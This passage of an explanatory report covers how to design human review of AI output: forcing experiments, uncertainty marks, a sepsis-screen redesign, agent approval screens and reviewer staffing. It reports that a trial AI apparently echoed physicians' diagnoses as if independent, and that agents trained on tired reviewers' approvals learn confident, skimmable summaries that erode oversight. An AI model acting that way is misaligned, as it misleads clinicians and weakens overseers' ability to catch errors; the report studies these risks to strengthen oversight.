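| Claims linked to evidence | A summary in which each fact opens the record behind it | Opens the records that could change her decision | Indirect experiments |
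| Marked uncertainty | An amber mark beside "payee has no website" | Checks that claim first | A trial with physicians |
| Changes highlighted | What the software has added since she last opened the case | Reads the additions and whatever they affect | Design advice |
| Own judgement first | The payment and the records, but no score | Enters "close" or "escalate", then sees the AI's view | Experiments with the public and clinicians |

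All five can hide information. An investigator who never clicks the button for more detail will miss what it would have shown. Highlighted changes draw attention to new text, so an old mistake that the software has carried over looks like fact.

### Asking for a judgement first

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion is a form of cognitive forcing, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. It is used because people find a suggestion hard to ignore once they have seen it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

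Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others had to click for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing them and then decide whether to change it.

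| When the AI was wrong | Explained AI | Explained AI with forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI on which ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | 30% | 26% | n/a |

Forcing helped, but people who never saw the AI's wrong answer still did much better. The fall from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three kinds of forcing.

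However, forcing did not improve results over the whole set of questions. Participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they did about five percentage points worse when it was right, though that gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, forcing would suit an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time but not one that is wrong in 2% of cases, because a 19-point gain on the few errors would not make up for a five-point loss on everything else.

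Participants in the experiment found the forced designs more complex, but they found the task equally difficult and did not rate the designs significantly lower for trust or for whether they would like to use them often. The experiment is often cited as evidence that people dislike forcing, but that claim rests on correlations showing that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Some participants may have disliked a system because they had noticed its mistakes.

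Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. That was true for getting both choices right, but people low in the trait improved nearly as much at finding the ingredient to remove, gaining 17 points compared with 21 for people high in it.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, particularly among participants who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking (low "need for cognition"). *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder version that showed only part of an explanation. In its experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest route through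 a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but *AI Watchdog* describes partial solutions as less effective than complete ones.

The most relevant trial for hospitals found no clear benefit from having physicians give their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first, and the other gave their own first. Both groups then saw a table of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

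Physicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians reject bad advice.

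Answering first added about a minute to the ten and a half minutes each case otherwise took. Among physicians who followed the instructions, it added a minute and a half.

In the trial, the AI also apparently borrowed from the physician's answer when it was supposed to list diagnoses independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The software should withhold the physician's answer until the model has produced its own. Otherwise, the physician may mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for a second opinion.

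### Marking doubtful answers and linking claims to evidence

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing uncertainty to 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

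The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a small mark, which takes little time to read, can help trained professionals. But the group received both cues, so we can't tell which one worked. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a physician would normally see. The three rating models could also all miss the same mistake, as the five submodels did with faint brain bleeds, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer.

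Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on generative AI and found support for expressions of uncertainty, especially in the first person ("I'm not sure"), and for explanations that help people verify an answer. Some uncertain advice may be better left out. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a study of 227 radiologists, in which uncertain AI recommendations harmed performance. He proposed showing AI help only when the clinician is unsure. Withholding advice could work for a single scan, but in a long summary it makes more sense to mark a doubtful claim, because the reviewer needs that sentence to follow the case.

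Marking claims for the reviewer to check saves time only if the reviewer skips the unmarked ones. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the software marks four claims, including one of the errors. At 30 seconds each, checking only the marked claims takes two minutes instead of ten for all 20. The other error remains in the summary, and the reviewer has less reason to look for it than if nothing had been marked.

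Links to source records can reduce the time each check takes. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five experiments with a total of 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A link to the exact line in a record saves much more time than a link to a 40-page file. If a link to the exact line cuts each check from 30 seconds to ten, ten checks take 100 seconds instead of five minutes.

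Those experiments tested explanations in general, so they support evidence links only indirectly. Links could also backfire because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, some users treat the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A bank could check for this by planting a few links that lead to the wrong record and counting how many investigators notice.

### What clinicians and exam graders asked for

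In one interview study, researchers showed prototype displays of AI early-warning scores to 15 doctors and nurses with at least five years' experience in critical care. The scores predict which patients will deteriorate. Participants found the scores most useful for deciding whom to see first, and wanted to see whether a score was rising or falling. One said that a high but falling score would probably not draw their attention.

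Many participants cared less about how the software had calculated a score than about what the score meant for the patient. They wanted the score beside related facts, such as how much extra oxygen the patient was getting, and some suggested greying out old laboratory results. A more elaborate chart, which used comet-shaped marks to show how readings had varied, was unpopular. One participant warned that new colours would cause trouble if they clashed with those in the hospital's record system.

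The researchers changed the displays after seven interviews, partly by replacing several condition-specific scores with one general score. They asked what people preferred but did not measure whether anyone found a sick patient sooner. One participant suspected that colleagues' opinions about displays had little to do with evidence.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people who had graded student work. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most started regrading every answer themselves, then realised they couldn't finish. Some felt useless, bored or frustrated. Participants decided it would be better to concentrate on important groups, such as students just below the pass mark.

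The participants then drew interfaces on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or filter the answers. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, because it tempted people to grade each one again, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added reminders to take a break or stop after a set time.

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of work design called SMART, which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 considerations for designers, including task variety, feedback, role clarity and overload. The researchers stress that these can conflict. For example, showing a reviewer how many cases she hasn't checked gives her feedback but may make her feel she has to check them all.

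The advice is plausible, but nobody used the paper designs to catch errors. Without an accept button, unread answers pass automatically. That is reasonable for low-stakes marks that a student can appeal, but a hospital that needs a doctor to approve every note can't use this design.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that AI systems should explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's own terms, instead of listing feature weights. They interviewed and observed six home-care nursing staff in Germany, interviewed six AI experts, and drew up ten design principles with sample screens. Nurses with different training and first languages could benefit from explanations written for them. But a fluent explanation of a drug dose can be just as persuasive when the dose is wrong, so the explanation should still show the readings behind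 the dose.

### A sepsis screen, item by item

An invented redesign of the screen for the woman who had bowel surgery shows how these methods could work together.

| Item on the old screen | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, age, "day 2 after bowel surgery" | Stays at the top | Surgery may explain some of the readings |
| Score of 68, threshold of 60 | The score stays, with its value six hours ago; the threshold goes | The alert already shows that she is over it |
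| Bars for heart rate, white cell count and blood pressure | Become readings with times and normal ranges | The doctor can check a reading but not a number of points |
| Chart of all 15 readings | Moves behind a "Why?" button | She rarely needs all of them |
| Normal lactate, low urine output | Move from the chart to the main screen | One counts against sepsis and the other for it |
| "1 in 8 recent alerts was sepsis" | Stays as one line | She can read it in a second |
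| Chart of the model's accuracy this year | Goes to the monitoring team | It doesn't help with this patient |
| Draft clinical note | Moves to its own screen | Checking it is a separate task |
| Box for typing a reason to dismiss | Becomes a choice of buttons, with as many clicks to agree as to dismiss | Agreeing should not be the easy way out |

The doctor now has five readings to check instead of 15. At ten seconds each, that takes 50 seconds instead of two and a half minutes. The screen must still show the facts that could change her mind, including any that count against the model's answer. It must also show the time of each reading, because a normal lactate from yesterday morning is weak reassurance.

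Asking the clinician for her judgement first could work for the draft note, but not for the alert, because the alert itself reveals the model's output. If she typed "abdomen tender" before opening the draft, the software could highlight the line "no abdominal pain" as a conflict and link it to the recording. That would take a few seconds and use what she found at the bedside before the AI's version could displace it.

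Someone still has to choose which five readings appear, and that choice will be wrong for some patients. Before replacing the old screen, the hospital should have doctors review the same cases on both screens, including cases where the model is wrong, and compare the time taken and the errors caught.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching records, writing to a customer and updating a file, and may pause for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that these approvals require more memory and context than current screens support. The reviewer must judge the proposed action while keeping track of the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done and what could go wrong next. The information she needs is scattered across long logs that grow faster than she can read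 them.

Suppose an agent investigating the building firm asks for approval 12 times, and its ninth request is to email the foreign payee. To judge that request, the investigator must remember that the agent found a second account at step four, and realise that the email could warn a launderer. A box with "Allow" and "Deny" shows her neither fact. She may also have stopped reading the requests after eight harmless ones, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

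They suggest setting limits in advance on what the agent may do without asking, letting software check anything that needs no judgement, and grouping related actions into one list of changes. For the building firm, the agent could search freely inside the bank, then present its additions to the case file together. It would still ask separately before emailing the payee, because nobody can take an email back. Grouping reduces interruptions but gives the reviewer more to check at once, so a batch that runs to several screens would bring back the original problem.

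The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on what people approve, approvals from tired reviewers teach it to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval more likely. The paper reports no new experiment, and how often this happens is unknown. A company could reduce the risk by auditing approvals before using them for training.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

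Better screens reduce the minutes per case, but someone still has to supply the minutes. A simple staffing formula is:

Reviewers needed = (cases per hour × minutes per case) / (60 × target utilisation)

If 24 cases arrive per hour and each takes ten minutes, the team has 240 minutes of review to do every hour. If the target is for reviewers to spend 80% of their working time on cases, each hour of work covers 48 minutes of review, so the team needs 240/48, or five reviewers working at any moment. If each reviewer also spends ten minutes of every hour on a break and five on handovers, she is available for 45 minutes, so the shift needs 5/0.75, or about seven people.

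The next table shows how long a case waits before its review begins when the whole team shares one queue. The figures come from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing, and assume random arrivals and review times, like the earlier single-reviewer model. The average wait is the chance that everyone is busy, multiplied by the minutes per case and divided by the number of spare reviewers. In the first row, 240 minutes of work an hour keeps four of the five reviewers busy on average, leaving one spare. The chance that all five are busy is 55%, so the average wait is 0.55 × 10/1, or 5.5 minutes.

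| Situation | Reviewers working | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 cases an hour, 10 minutes each | 5 | 80% | 5.5 minutes |
| One reviewer is absent | 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 10% of cases get a second reader | 5 | 88% | 12 minutes |
| Reviewers record their own judgement first, adding 1.5 minutes | 5 | 92% | 23 minutes |
| Same extra step, with another reviewer | 6 | 77% | 4 minutes |

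In a team that is already busy, an extra minute and a half per case quadruples the wait unless the team gets another reviewer. Answering first added about that much time for some physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much friction can also add to cognitive load and reduce performance.

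The minutes per case should come from reviewers who are checking properly. If an overworked team has got its average down to six minutes by skipping records, the formula gives three reviewers instead of five, and a team of three would have to keep skipping them. The arrival rate should come from the busiest regular hour, since a daily average doesn't show the Monday morning backlog.

The same figures can be used to set a caseload limit. At 80% utilisation, each reviewer handles 4.8 ten-minute cases an hour, or about 29 in six hours at the screen. A limit protects reviewers only if the organisation has decided what happens to the cases above it. A bank could leave a low-risk payment until the next day, but a hospital would have to send a sepsis alert to someone else. If nobody else is free, a manager should have to decide which alerts to drop, because otherwise the reviewer will click through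 them too fast to check them properly.

### Breaks, rotation, second readers and authority to stop

Breast screening gives only partial support for frequent breaks, since experts read up to 200 cases without a clear fall in the cancers they found. A reviewer who can't set her own pace may need breaks more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends breaks at fixed times, plus extra ones when a reviewer misses a planted error. But one miss is weak evidence of tiredness. A rested reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors still misses one in five, so the rule would often send her on a break she doesn't need.

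Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, including doing the same work with and without AI. A doctor who writes some notes herself keeps the skill she needs to judge an AI draft. Rotation suits short, separate cases such as card payments better than money-laundering investigations that run for hours, because reviewers can't pass on everything they have in mind when they hand over a case.

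A second reader adds protection only if the first reader doesn't become less careful as a result. Limiting second readings to a random 10% of cases keeps costs down and prevents the first reader from knowing which cases a colleague will see. An organisation can also require a second reading for actions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a customer's account. Neither reader should benefit from approving the output. The Chinese loan officers did, because they were judged partly on approvals.

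Faas and colleagues cite an argument by Sterz and others that a person can oversee AI effectively only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job well. The power to intervene includes the authority to stop a system. Suppose a doctor finds the same invented drug in three notes drafted by an AI scribe in one morning. If she can only correct each note, her colleagues will keep seeing the same error all afternoon. A rule that lets any reviewer pause the scribe for one clinic after three similar errors would limit the harm while the hospital's technical staff investigate.

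Stopping an AI scribe means staff have to write the notes themselves. If writing a note takes eight minutes and checking a draft takes three, a clinic that sees 12 patients an hour needs an extra hour of staff time for every hour the scribe is off. Reviewers will hesitate to stop the scribe if doing so leaves their colleagues with that much extra work, so the clinic needs a plan for it, such as shorter notes or fewer appointments until the scribe is back.

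### Routing work by signs of strain

Some researchers propose giving reviewers fewer or simpler cases when they seem to be under strain. Software can look for signs of strain in a reviewer's body, behaviour or surroundings.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) designed a system to estimate the cognitive load of a sailor who watches cybersecurity alerts on a submarine alongside other duties. The system uses data the vessel already records. For example, more than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load. They rejected body sensors for this setting. Such sensors have estimated load with more than 90% accuracy in laboratories, but people have to wear them or sit in front of eye trackers.

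When load is high, the system handles more low-value alerts itself and shows the sailor only the riskiest step of an AI's reasoning instead of the whole chain. When load is low, the sailor reviews more, which helps maintain skill. The system can also pass a difficult case to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate.

The system could hide alerts when missing one would be most dangerous for the crew. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of a real attack separately from the sailor's load. When an attack is likely, the system shows more alerts even if the sailor is busy. They also require it to keep every alert it handled alone for later audit, and to send the sailor a random sample of them. They present their central idea, that surroundings predict how well people review, as a hypothesis to test, and they have not calibrated the thresholds against anyone's performance.

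A hospital version could measure load by the number of patients per nurse, admissions in the past hour and alerts still open. But a ward is often busy because its patients are very sick, so load and danger would rise together more often than assumed in the submarine design. A patient who deteriorated on a busy night could get less human attention than the same patient on a quiet one. It would be safer to respond to high load by calling in another reviewer, and to hide only alerts that clinicians had already judged to be of little use.

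Behavioural signs of strain are easy to collect because software already logs how fast a reviewer works, how often she disagrees with the AI and whether she opens the supporting records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that tracking this behaviour is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know this may open records without reading them. Speed is also an ambiguous sign of strain, since experts can work fast too.

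Body sensors raise a more serious privacy problem. A nurse's heart-rate record can show signs of an illness or pregnancy that she has not told her employer about. Her consent means little if she loses the lighter caseload by refusing the sensor. Collecting data about the ward instead avoids most of this, but when only one doctor works the night shift, a record of the ward's strain is in effect a record of that doctor's strain.

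An employer that used individual data could limit the harm by calculating strain on the reviewer's own device, sending only a request for fewer cases, and deleting the readings at the end of the shift. It would also have to allow for differences between people, or a reviewer who is naturally slow could appear strained every day and lose the interesting cases. A plain "I need a break" button collects none of this information, but it works only if reviewers notice their own fatigue, which people often fail to do, and if managers don't hold its use against them.
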